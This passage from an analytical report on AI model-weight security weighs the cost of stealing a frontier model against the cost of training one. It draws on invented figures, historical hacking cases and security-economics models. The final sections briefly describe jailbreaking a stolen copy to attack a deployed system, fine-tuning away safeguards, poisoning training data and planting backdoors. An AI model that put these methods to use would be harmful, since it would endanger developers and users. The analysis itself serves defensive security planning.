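The table gives invented figures for a state that steals a frontier model. The developer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the theft with ordinary monitoring and a 90 per cent chance with good monitoring. Investigators can attribute 60 per cent of detected thefts in both cases, so the overall chance of attribution is 30 per cent with ordinary monitoring and 54 per cent with good monitoring.

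| Response | Harm to the attacker's state | Chance of the response after attribution | Expected cost, ordinary monitoring | Expected cost, good monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indictments | $5 million | 80% | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Sanctions on the organisations involved | $100 million | 50% | $15 million | $27 million |
| Expulsion of diplomats | $20 million | 30% | $1.8 million | $3.2 million |
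| Retaliatory hacking | $200 million | 20% | $12 million | $21.6 million |
| New trade restrictions | $5 billion | 10% | $150 million | $270 million |
| **Total** | | | **$180 million** | **$324 million** |

More than four-fifths of the expected cost comes from trade restrictions, although they are the least likely response. A developer's estimate of the total is therefore mostly a guess about one unlikely political decision. If the state expects those restrictions anyway, they aren't a cost of the theft, and the totals fall to $30 million and $54 million. Either would be small compared with an R of several billion dollars.

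Attributing an attack depends on accumulating clues. FireEye says it never finds a "smoking gun". It looks at the resources the operation needed, how distinctive its tools were, whom it targeted and what mistakes the attackers made, such as leaving a language setting in the software or working regular office hours in one time zone. A careful attacker can plant false clues, but they have to be consistent.

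The distillation campaigns of early 2026 were much easier to trace. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through data attached to their requests. It matched other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's published product plans. Someone stealing weights doesn't need to open an account or pay a bill, so Anthropic's confidence in these cases is little evidence that it could identify a thief.

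### The 2015 agreement and the fall in intrusions

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or "knowingly support" others who did. The promises followed more than a year of US pressure. In May 2014 the US Department of Justice indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with commercial hacking. Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

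Intrusions fell steeply. FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

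The decline began in mid-2014, too early for either the agreement or the 2015 sanctions order to have started it, though the order may have helped sustain it. The indictments fit the timing better, but so do other explanations. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, and public reports had been exposing Chinese groups since early 2013. FireEye attributes the decline to all of these along with American pressure, and a single series of monthly counts cannot show how much each contributed.

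Some of the decline may have been a change of method. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports a common view that the groups had cut back on the noisy activity that made them easy to detect. Greg Austin, a specialist on Chinese cyber policy, adds that they had probably moved from collecting everything to choosing their targets precisely. Other groups shifted their attacks to different countries. Gadgets 360's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) quotes a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky who saw a flurry of new attacks on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently switched from attacking American energy companies to attacking the Russian government.

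FireEye sees mainly what happens to its own customers, so it could have missed quieter attacks. But it had no commercial reason to invent a decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016) reports that the company cut its revenue forecast for the year by about 9 per cent, partly because each breach took less work to clean up. That is good evidence that something had changed, but smaller and more careful break-ins would also have reduced the work.

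The improvement did not last, at least for Chinese hacking as a whole. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* (2017) describes hackers breaking into foreign companies to read what executives were telling trade officials, which is hard to distinguish from commercial spying. The Cipher Brief's later article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that China-related activity rose 150 per cent in 2024. CrowdStrike counted all kinds of activity, so its figure is not directly comparable with FireEye's.

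American pressure probably contributed to the fall, though nobody can isolate how much. Even if it caused the whole fall, that should reassure an AI company only a little, because a government that cuts back on hacking presumably drops the least valuable operations first, and a frontier model would be among the most valuable targets. In April and May 2016, when FireEye's count was close to its lowest, three Chinese groups were inside the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or materials for them, although FireEye saw no data leave.

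Another gap in the agreement is that it covers only theft for commercial advantage, so a government that stole a model could say it wanted the model for its army. FireEye had the same difficulty classifying thefts of navigation technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

### The theft of officials' email in 2023

The victims of the stolen Microsoft key included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. That summer, Patel asked Amodei whether the lack of publicly known disasters meant that ordinary technology companies were secure enough. Amodei cited this theft as evidence against that idea. He thought the record fit better with the idea that when something is valuable enough, "someone acts and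 it's stolen".

The diplomatic setting makes his example stronger. FireEye had noticed a dip in hacking just before Xi's visit to Washington in 2015, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. But in June 2023 Storm-0558 was reading the email of staff preparing the US secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The group had also kept hacking after an earlier public accusation. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google's researchers connected at least one part of it to a 2009 attack on Google and dozens of other companies, for which Google had publicly blamed China thirteen years before the Storm-0558 intrusion.

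Still, a record of successful thefts makes deterrence look weaker than it is, because nobody outside a government hears about the operations it calls off for fear of the consequences. The email theft was also traditional espionage against officials, which most large states practise and the 2015 agreement did not cover.

Microsoft had also made the theft cheap. The board concluded that the company could have prevented it, and that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021, after a manual replacement led to a major outage, and had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still in use. The case therefore shows that fear of penalties will not protect a valuable target with weak defences, but not whether that fear could change an attacker's decision when the theft would already be expensive.

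Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, returned to the subject with Amodei in early 2025. Amodei thought keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from US counterintelligence and the models themselves. Schneider doubted that the government could offer others much protection, since it had been unable to protect Raimondo's email.

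### Penalties over AI technology in 2026

In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the targets were Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology; MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had given it seed money in return for a stake; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Sanctioning an investor may make it harder for the next thief to raise money. But the sanctions came three and a half years after Ding finished copying the files, and the Chinese state must lose little when five companies lose some business. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

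Distillation has led to similar threats. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February, and in July US officials were reportedly considering investigations and sanctions. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry responded by accusing the United States of "AI hegemony", saying that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and again threatening countermeasures. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. A US administration that wants to punish a theft will face opposition from American businesses as well as from China.

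The heaviest measures concern chips. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule in November 2026, while American AI companies were also restricting Chinese developers' use of their models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

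For a company in Moonshot's position, a delay like that could do far more damage than any indictment. The threat of chip controls can discourage a developer from stealing weights, but only until a government imposes them, and these restrictions apply to Chinese developers whether or not they steal anything. Once in force, the controls also raise R. They can then encourage theft, because a developer that can no longer train its own equivalent model on time has more reason to want somebody else's.

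None of these cases involves a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. They suggest that the response to such a theft could be slow and contested, but it might be much stronger than in these cases because the stakes would be higher.

### Attackers with little to lose

A government faces smaller diplomatic costs when it can plausibly deny its part in an attack. FireEye found that hackers in China included soldiers, contractors, criminals and self-appointed patriots, and that it was often hard to tell how far the state directed any of them. Investigators may therefore identify a group without being able to identify its employer. If hiring contractors halves the chance that anyone can blame the state, it also halves every expected cost in the table.

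Criminals acting for themselves have no diplomatic relations to damage. They risk prison, but the risk is small if they live in a country that won't extradite them. An insider bears a legal risk that whoever receives the stolen material may escape. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges in Ding's case. If the dismissal stands, the government with the most to gain from such a theft will have avoided formal blame.

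New sanctions have little effect on a state that is already under nearly all of them. North Korea has little trade with the United States left to lose, and a country at war with the developer's country has even less reason to worry about an indictment. In such cases, even perfect attribution can add nothing to the cost of an attack.

A government might also believe that a stolen model would give it a decisive advantage, which could make the loss of some trade look acceptable. Amodei told Patel that stealing very advanced AI would come to seem like stealing nuclear missiles. If the state can train an equivalent model, the threat of penalties can still push it to do that instead. This argument fails if the advantage depends on having the model sooner, because a thief can use the weights immediately, while a training run takes months.

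The expected penalty for an attack is higher when people have to be physically present. Amodei remarked that some of the most expensive attacks involve going into the data centre, and said Anthropic had worked hard to keep its data centres in the United States. A burglar may leave a fingerprint or be tried in an American court, while a hacker abroad leaves entries in a log. A government would also have more trouble explaining away an armed break-in on another country's soil. If the chance of attribution were 90 per cent for a physical theft and 30 per cent for a remote one, the responses in the table would cost the attacker an expected $540 million instead of $180 million. A developer that closes the remote routes therefore raises both the attacker's expected penalty and the direct cost of the theft.

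### What a developer can influence

The developer has considerable control over detection. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its own key, but the State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had paid extra for a detailed record of who opened which mailbox and had written its own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search that record. The staff investigated even though the alarm had gone off falsely before and the activity could have passed for normal.

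Attribution depends partly on what evidence survives. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the board heard that it might have begun earlier, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days. If a thief stays hidden for longer than that, the evidence may be deleted before anyone looks for it. The developer can keep its records for years and share technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, as Anthropic does with signs of distillation. In the table, moving from ordinary to good monitoring adds $144 million to the attacker's expected costs.

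It may also be possible to recognise a stolen model when somebody uses it. Amodei told Schneider that people can often see when one model has been distilled from another because the two have similar mannerisms, and that he would like to turn this into a statistical test. An unaltered stolen copy should be easier to recognise than a distilled model, since it is identical to the original. Such comparisons would expose a thief who sold access to the public, but nobody else could make them if a military ran the model on its own isolated computers.

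The $144 million counts only if the government would act on what the developer finds, and the developer has little influence over that. Officials may stay quiet to protect an intelligence source or a trade negotiation, and a new administration may have other priorities. Events elsewhere can also undo years of preparation. In early 2013, after detailed public reports on Chinese hacking, Obama was preparing to confront Xi about it at a summit in June. Shortly before they met, Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to American surveillance, and much of the pressure on China dissipated.

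## Comparing the two costs under uncertainty

A developer with rough figures for R and for each part of an attacker's costs can combine them in a short calculation. Doubling or halving one input can change the result from pass to fail, so the developer also needs to estimate how uncertain each input is.

### The expected cost of a successful theft

Let C be the direct cost of one attempt and O the value of the tools and opportunities it uses up. Let D be the penalty if the victim's government blames the attacker and responds, and q the chance of that happening. Each attempt then costs the attacker C + O + qD on average. If an attempt succeeds with chance p and the attacker keeps trying until it has the weights, it needs 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost per success is

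A = (C + O + qD) / p

A now includes the diplomatic and operational burdens that Amodei mentioned to Patel.

In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues use a similar calculation to decide whether a rational thief would attack a company. In their example, an attempt costs $14,000, succeeds one time in ten and brings in $150,000 if it works. Penalties average $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The thief would lose an average of $100 per attempt, so he would not attack. Each success would cost him $151,000 on average, including penalties, compared with the $150,000 it brings in. The cost benchmark makes the same comparison with R in place of the thief's gain.

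### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A state considers stealing a model that it could train itself for $500 million. Each attempt costs $10 million directly and uses up tools and opportunities worth $20 million. There is a 50 per cent chance of a penalty worth $100 million, and one attempt in ten succeeds.

Direct spending alone gives $10 million / 0.1, or $100 million. The developer fails the test, because theft costs a fifth as much as training. The full sum gives

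A = ($10 million + $20 million + 0.5 × $100 million) / 0.1 = $800 million

and the developer passes by 60 per cent. Seven-eighths of the $800 million comes from O and qD, for which the evidence is weakest. A developer should therefore report both results, since a reader who doubts that governments would punish a theft will care more about the $100 million.

The next table changes one input at a time.

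| Change | A for each model | Result against R of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800 million | Pass |
| p rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | $400 million | Fail |
| q falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | $400 million | Fail |
| One intrusion yields three models of similar value | $267 million | Fail |
| O falls to zero | $600 million | Pass |
| C falls to zero | $700 million | Pass |

The developer fails the test if p rises above 0.16, q falls below 0.2 or D falls below $40 million, with the other inputs held fixed. No reduction in C or O alone would change the result. In this example, AI tools that only made attacks cheaper would matter little, but tools that doubled the attacker's chance of success would make the developer fail.

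Smaller errors can also change the result when combined. With p at 0.15, A is $533 million, and with q at 0.3, A is $600 million, so the developer passes in both cases. With both changes, A is $400 million and the developer fails.

Estimates of p are sensitive to small errors because a theft usually takes several steps. Buldas and colleagues multiply the chances of the steps together, so five steps that each succeed 63 per cent of the time give a p of about 0.1. If the true figure for each step is 73 per cent, p is about 0.2. An error of ten percentage points per step, which few experts would consider large, therefore halves A.

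The formula also uses the same expected penalty whether or not an attempt succeeds. Nine attempts in ten fail in the example, and a government may do little about a failed break-in. If the expected penalty were still $50 million after a success but only $10 million after a failure, it would average $14 million per attempt. A would fall to $440 million, and the developer would fail the test. This is a good reason to estimate the two penalties separately, as Buldas and colleagues do.

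### Attempts that affect one another

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the defender does not learn from them. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, make the same assumption about attempts, so the chance of at least one success in y attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^y

A is an average, so the actual cost of getting the weights could be much lower or higher. If p is 0.1, the attacker in the example has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at the first attempt, for $80 million. Ten attempts would cost $800 million and give it a 65 per cent chance. A state that wants a 90 per cent chance would have to budget for 22 attempts, at $1.76 billion, which is more than twice A.

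Attempts are not independent if p mainly reflects doubt about whether a method works at all. Suppose a flaw exists at one AI company in ten. An attacker that tries to exploit it ten times at the same company will succeed every time or never, and will usually know which after the first attempt. The $800 million then makes sense only as an average over many companies.

Theft becomes more expensive if the defender learns from failed attempts. If each failure leads to repairs that cut p by a fifth, the cost per expected success rises from $800 million on the first attempt to $1 billion on the second and $1.25 billion on the third. Even an attacker that never gave up would have only about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding. But attackers also learn from failures, which could raise p.

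Böhme and Moore (2010) model a contest in which the attacker exploits the cheapest weakness, the defender fixes it, and the attacker moves to the next cheapest. The defender knows what its protections cost but is unsure which attacks are cheapest. It often does best by leaving some weaknesses alone until an attacker exploits them. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that could add protections later started with 9, compared with 12 for a defender that could not. It suffered attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds instead of 2.4 per cent, but its return on security spending was 53 per cent instead of 31 per cent.

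That strategy suits a bank facing card fraud better than an AI company. In Böhme and Moore's example, a successful attack costs the defender 2.5 per cent of the asset's value, and the game continues. An AI developer cannot take back stolen weights, so it can learn from failed attempts but cannot safely wait for a successful one.

### Several models from one break-in

When an intruder can take three models, A is better compared with the cost of training all the models the intruder would take and wants. Dividing A by three is a shortcut that works if training each model separately would cost $500 million, because the intruder then gets $1.5 billion worth of training for $800 million. But models from one company share research, data and sometimes an entire early stage of training. If the attacker could train all three for $700 million, the developer would still pass the test, because stealing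 them would cost more. An old model adds little to the training cost if the newest can do everything it can.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that algorithmic insights are spread across source code, documents, communications and experimental systems, so an intruder searching a company's network for weights could also find many of them. If those insights would save the thief $200 million on its next model, that amount should be added to R.

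RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. But if one set of credentials opens everything on those systems, concentrating the weights also increases what an intruder gains from a single success. If each model has separate keys and administrators, an intruder who takes one has to start again for the next. The models' defences must actually be separate, though. Schechter and Smith argue that when several targets share the same defences, a thief who has beaten them once runs very little extra risk by attacking the others.

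### The value of time and the price of scarce chips

R includes what the attacker spends on training but not what the attacker loses by waiting. Buldas and colleagues analyse a software company that fears a "forestalling release", in which a competitor steals its unfinished code and releases a product before the company does. The competitor gains market share by being first, and that share may be worth far more than the cost of writing the code.

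Let w be the value to the attacker of having the model one month earlier, and M any extra amount it must pay because chips are scarce. The most it would pay for a theft is then

R + M + w × (months to train − months to steal)

Suppose training takes eight months, theft takes two, and each month saved is worth $40 million to the attacker. Stealing the model saves six months, worth $240 million, so an attacker that could train it for $500 million would pay up to $740 million to steal it. In the worked example, A is $800 million, so the developer still deters the attacker.

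Suppose the attacker is also short of chips. If computing accounts for $357 million of R and the shortage raises that cost by 50 per cent, M is about $179 million. The attacker would then pay up to $919 million, and theft becomes the better choice. The developer should add M only if it calculated R at ordinary market prices. The $25 billion estimate for a newcomer under export controls, for example, already includes a premium. M should also include the value of the other work that the attacker's existing chips could have done during the training run.

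An attacker short of chips gains less from an early start, because it can run fewer copies of the model it steals, and this lowers w. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a model that needs a hundred times as much computation for each answer can do only a hundredth as many tasks at once on the same chips.

Theft can also be slower than training. RAND's OC4 operations take about a year. An attacker that made one such attempt at a time, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, would wait ten years on average for a model it could have trained in eight months. Ten simultaneous attempts would cost $800 million and have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, which works out to about $1.2 billion per successful batch. Theft saves time only if the attacker has a quick or reliable way in.

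A patient attacker may not be willing to pay even R. If its training costs fall fourfold a year, it could wait a year and train the model for $125 million. If having the model is worth only $10 million a month to it, going without the model for 20 months (a year of waiting and eight months of training) would cost it another $200 million. Waiting would cost $325 million in total, so the attacker would not pay more than about that much to have the model immediately.

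### Gordon and Loeb's model of security spending

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a widely used model of how much a company should spend on security. It starts from the company's own losses instead of the attacker's costs. Let v be the chance of a breach, L the loss it would cause, z the amount the company spends on extra security, and s(z, v) the chance of a breach after that spending. The company chooses z to minimise

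s(z, v) × L + z

Each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes a hypothetical manufacturer with $100 million of data at risk and a 20 per cent chance of a breach. The first million dollars of security halves that chance, saving an expected $10 million. The second saves $3.3 million and the fourth only $1 million, so the company has no reason to spend a fifth. For two broad classes of the breach probability function s, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL.

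This limit can conflict with the cost benchmark. A developer with an expected loss of $100 million would spend at most $37 million, even if it needed to spend $60 million to raise A above R. An extended version of the model raises the limit by counting harm to outsiders. Willemson also shows, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, that the best amount to spend can approach 50 per cent of the expected loss under the original conditions, and 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed slightly.

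According to Willemson, nobody knows how much a defender's spending raises an attacker's costs, which is a more serious gap for anyone trying to meet the cost benchmark. A developer can calculate that A has to rise by $300 million, but not how much security spending that would take.

Ebel and Mitra add a rational attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model and find that the original generally recommends too little spending. In one of their examples, an attempt costs the attacker 1 unit, success is worth 10, and each attempt initially has a 75 per cent chance of working. As the defender spends more, each attempt becomes less likely to work, so the attacker at first makes more of them. The number rises from about two to a peak of nearly four, when the chance of success is about 24 per cent. The attacker gives up only when the chance falls below about 10 per cent, by which point the defender has spent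 6.9 units to avoid a loss of 10.

Ebel and Mitra call that last amount the "Price of Deterrence". If the gain in their formula is R, and each attempt costs $80 million as in the worked example, the attacker gives up when p falls to about 0.15. The earlier break-even figure of 0.16 differs slightly because Ebel and Mitra let the attacker make fractions of an attempt. A developer that improves its security, but not enough to make the attacker give up, may face more attempts than before.

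### Reporting a range for each attacker

A developer that estimates A at $800 million and R at $500 million should be far less certain that A exceeds R than those figures suggest. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true cost per attempt is within a factor of three of its estimate, and the same for p and R. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, each has a standard deviation of ln(3) / 1.645, or 0.67, and ln(A / R) has a standard deviation of 0.67 × √3, or 1.16. The developer's estimate of ln(A / R) is ln(800 / 500), or 0.47, which is 0.41 standard deviations above zero. The chance that A exceeds R is therefore about 66 per cent.

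To be 90 per cent sure of passing, the developer would need a best estimate for A of about $2.2 billion, or 4.4 times R. This multiple is one way to interpret Brundage's demand that theft cost "much" more than training, but it depends on how uncertain the estimates are.

When the assumptions are less simple, the developer can use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every input thousands of times and counts how often A exceeds R. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used such simulations to estimate the harm from nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For one of these, nine security experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.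 In the cost benchmark, however, apparent agreement about probabilities can hide a large disagreement about A. Two experts who put p at 0.02 and 0.1 differ by only eight percentage points, but their values of A differ fivefold.

The developer should do the calculation separately for each type of attacker. The figures in this table are again invented, and the ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals based on the same threefold uncertainty.

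| Attacker | A | R | Chance that A exceeds R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI company with much to lose in court | $2.3 billion ($490 million to $10.9 billion) | $300 million ($100 million to $900 million) | 96% |
| State with an AI industry | $800 million ($170 million to $3.8 billion) | $500 million ($170 million to $1.5 billion) | 66% |
| Heavily sanctioned state without one | $350 million ($74 million to $1.7 billion) | $2 billion ($670 million to $6 billion) | 7% |
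| Criminal group unable to train a model | $125 million ($26 million to $590 million) | No finite value | 0% |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless, because a rival company's fear of lawsuits does not deter a state that can steal the model cheaply.

A developer should also avoid averaging A itself. If p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, A is either $4 billion or $444 million. The average is $2.2 billion, which looks like a comfortable pass, but the developer has a 50 per cent chance of failing the test.

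Choosing the cheapest of several estimated routes introduces another error. Suppose a developer estimates that three routes would cost $800 million each, with the same threefold uncertainty and independent errors. At least one route probably costs less than the developer thinks, and the attacker will look for it. The cheapest route has an even chance of costing less than about $460 million, which is below R.

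Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers mainly so that experts could see where they disagree. A developer's calculation is useful for the same reason. If two people disagree about whether the developer passes the test, they can check whether they differ on p, D or the attacker's access to chips.

More data would not necessarily help. In *SoK*, a review of attempts to measure cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships can be spurious. For example, companies that attract more attacks may also spend more on security, which could make the spending appear to cause the attacks. A developer that compares break-ins at AI companies with their security budgets could be misled in the same way.

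### What a developer can measure

| Input | What the developer can measure | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| C | Prices of some tools; what its own testers spend on a break-in | How cheaply a state with existing access could do the same |
| O | Almost nothing | What the flaws, access and staff are worth to the attacker elsewhere |
| q | How often its monitoring catches test intrusions | Whether investigators could name the attacker and a government would respond |
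| D | Almost nothing | The response and the harm it would do to the attacker |
| p | How often test intrusions succeed | The chance for attackers more capable than the testers |
| Models per intrusion | Which models each system and administrator can reach | Which of them the attacker wants |
| R and M | Its own training costs | The attacker's chips, staff and knowledge |
| Time saved | How long its own training runs took | How long the attacker would need, and what a month is worth to it |

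Tests provide only weak evidence about even the measurable part of p. If skilled testers get the weights in one of ten serious attempts, the best estimate of p is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 44.5 per cent. At $80 million per attempt, A could be between $180 million and about $32 billion.

The public record of thefts does not narrow this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. A developer that knew it had defeated all 30 serious, comparable attempts against it could be 95 per cent confident that p was below about 10 per cent. But it cannot count the attempts it never noticed, and one of those may have succeeded.

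Experts can estimate some of the missing values. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers invited twenty specialists to estimate how much language models would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware. The starting point was a 25 per cent chance of success without AI, and the results suggested that the models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1, might add 5 to 10 per cent. Those numbers are now out of date, but a developer could use the same procedure to estimate p for each step of a theft.

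Such estimates are more reliable for some routes than for others. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the probabilities for software attacks and stolen credentials, but disagreed widely on those for physical entry, attacks through suppliers and the recruitment of staff. If the cheapest route to a developer's weights is through an employee, the developer's estimate of A depends on one of the probabilities that experts agree on least.

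## When passing the test does not protect what matters

The cost benchmark depends on what a model costs to make, which can be far more or far less than the damage a thief could do with it. Suppose one developer has a model that translates legal contracts, and another has one that can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If each model would cost $50 million to reproduce, both developers pass once a theft costs more than $50 million, although only the theft of the second model could lead to deaths.

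A company's commercial interests don't correct the mismatch. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that each further layer of security costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the public. They conclude that governments should share the cost of protection against the most capable states. Some of them work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers and so have an interest in that conclusion. But the underlying argument is ordinary economics, since a company that bears only part of the harm from a theft will spend too little on preventing it.

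### Why more security can add little

Defenders of the benchmark can reasonably reply that an actor able to train an equivalent model for $8 million will get the ability at that price, whether stealing the original would cost $9 million or $900 million. Against that actor, the developer's extra spending on security achieves almost nothing. The money might do more good if spent on measures that work however the attacker got the model. For biological attacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines.

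The reply is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. The same report discusses the marginal risk of open-weight releases and warns that small increases can add up to a large one. Thefts could add up in the same way. If five developers each decide that losing one more model would make little difference, a dangerous ability could become much easier to get.

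Even if the increases stay small, the reply applies only to actors that can train a model, and many of the people a developer worries about cannot train one.

### What money cannot buy

Estimating R in dollars means assuming that the actor can turn dollars into chips, engineers and a working training run. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) gives a formal example of an actor that can't, in a setting where many parties train a model together and none of them holds a complete set of weights. Suppose training takes computation C. An attacker might collect mismatched pieces of the model and make them work together through further training, which takes a fraction α of C. An attacker with more computation than αC but less than C can steal the model but cannot train it. If C is 6.5 million chip-hours, the earlier estimate for Kimi K2.5, and α is a tenth, anyone with between 650,000 and 6.5 million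 chip-hours is in this position.

A break-in that cost $1 billion would still save the attacker all the computation needed for training if it yielded a complete set of working weights. A state with plenty of money but no way to buy enough chips could find that worthwhile even if its rivals could train the same model for much less.

Theft can also give an attacker a model that it lacks the skill to train. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, argues that an adversary needs only one stolen file to match a developer's spending, talent and years of work. Aschenbrenner thought security was so poor that even North Korea might get the most advanced models. North Korea has capable state hackers but no leading AI company, so it is much better equipped to steal a model than to train one.

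Inside access is the hardest of these resources to convert into a training run. An administrator who can copy the weights may have neither the money nor the knowledge to train a model, and could trade that access for a training run only by selling the weights. Many people may have had such access. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though this was likely to become less common.

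### A model that costs $8 million to train and $9 million to steal

Suppose a model can help an untrained person make a pathogen. Reproducing it would have cost $500 million three years ago, but that cost, R, has since fallen to $8 million. Stealing it would cost an outsider $9 million, so the developer passes the test. The table shows what four invented actors could do, and what would change if the developer made the theft ten times as expensive.

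| Actor | Cheapest route to the ability | Cost | If A rises to $90 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with a competent training team | Train an equivalent | $8 million | No change |
| Group with $20 million and no training team | Hire hackers | $9 million | Cannot afford the theft |
| Group with a willing insider | Have the insider copy the weights | $200,000 | No change unless the developer also restricts insiders |
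| Group with $1 million and no insider | None | Not applicable | No change |

The reply about marginal risk holds for the state but not for the group with $20 million, because the developer's extra security would determine whether that group gets the ability. The group with an insider can steal the model for a fortieth of R, and no amount of protection against outsiders will stop it.

The group with $20 million would probably find hackers to steal a model before it found a team to train one. A training team has to work for months, rent thousands of chips and avoid attracting attention, and most qualified engineers have well-paid legal jobs. People who break into computers for money are already used to clients who don't give their reasons. This difference may not last, because as training gets cheaper, methods spread and a smaller team can do the work.

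The developer passes here only because it used the state's R for everyone. R has no finite value for a group that can't train a model, so the developer fails against that group. Correcting the mistake doesn't help the developer decide what to do, however, because it would fail whether A were $9 million, $90 million or $9 billion, even though the group with $20 million could afford only the first.

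The actors most able to train a frontier model are mostly not the ones most likely to misuse it. An AI company that sold a pathogen-making assistant to a violent group would risk prosecution and the loss of its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that thieves would not face the legal, reputational and commercial constraints that give AI companies reasons to deploy their models safely. In the example, an actor that could pay R to train the model usually has much more to lose than many of the people who would pay A to steal it.

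A thief can also pass the model on to people who could neither steal nor train it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that other states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, though he doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. The thief could also profit from smaller buyers. If it sold ten copies of the model in the example for $1.5 million each, it would make $6 million after the cost of the theft, and each buyer would pay less than a fifth of R.

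### Thefts that training cannot replace

Some thieves want one particular model, so the price of an equivalent does not matter to them. A rival, for example, might want to find weaknesses in a company's model. The company can watch for suspicious requests when people use the model online, but it cannot see what a thief does with a private copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may already be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones. An exact copy should work better, because a model with the same test scores may not have the same flaws.

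Suppose a bank uses the model to handle customers' requests. A thief could try millions of messages on the stolen copy until one made it ignore its safeguards, then send that message to the bank. The bank's other protections might stop the attack, but the developer could not have noticed the attempts that led to it.

Removing safeguards from the stolen copy is easier. Sella Nevo, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, says thieves can train a model a little further to undo the restrictions its developer trained into it, and that people learned from the leak of Meta's Llama model how weak such restrictions are. An actor able to train an equivalent model could leave the safeguards out from the start, so the cost benchmark still works for an attacker who only wants an unrestricted model. It fails when the attacker's target is the system other people use.

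Sabotage may not require taking the weights. The Cipher Brief treats theft and sabotage as separate motives for China to attack AI companies' unreleased models. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover both in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protection against the most capable states. They want companies to prevent attackers from slipping harmful examples into the training data or planting a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later.

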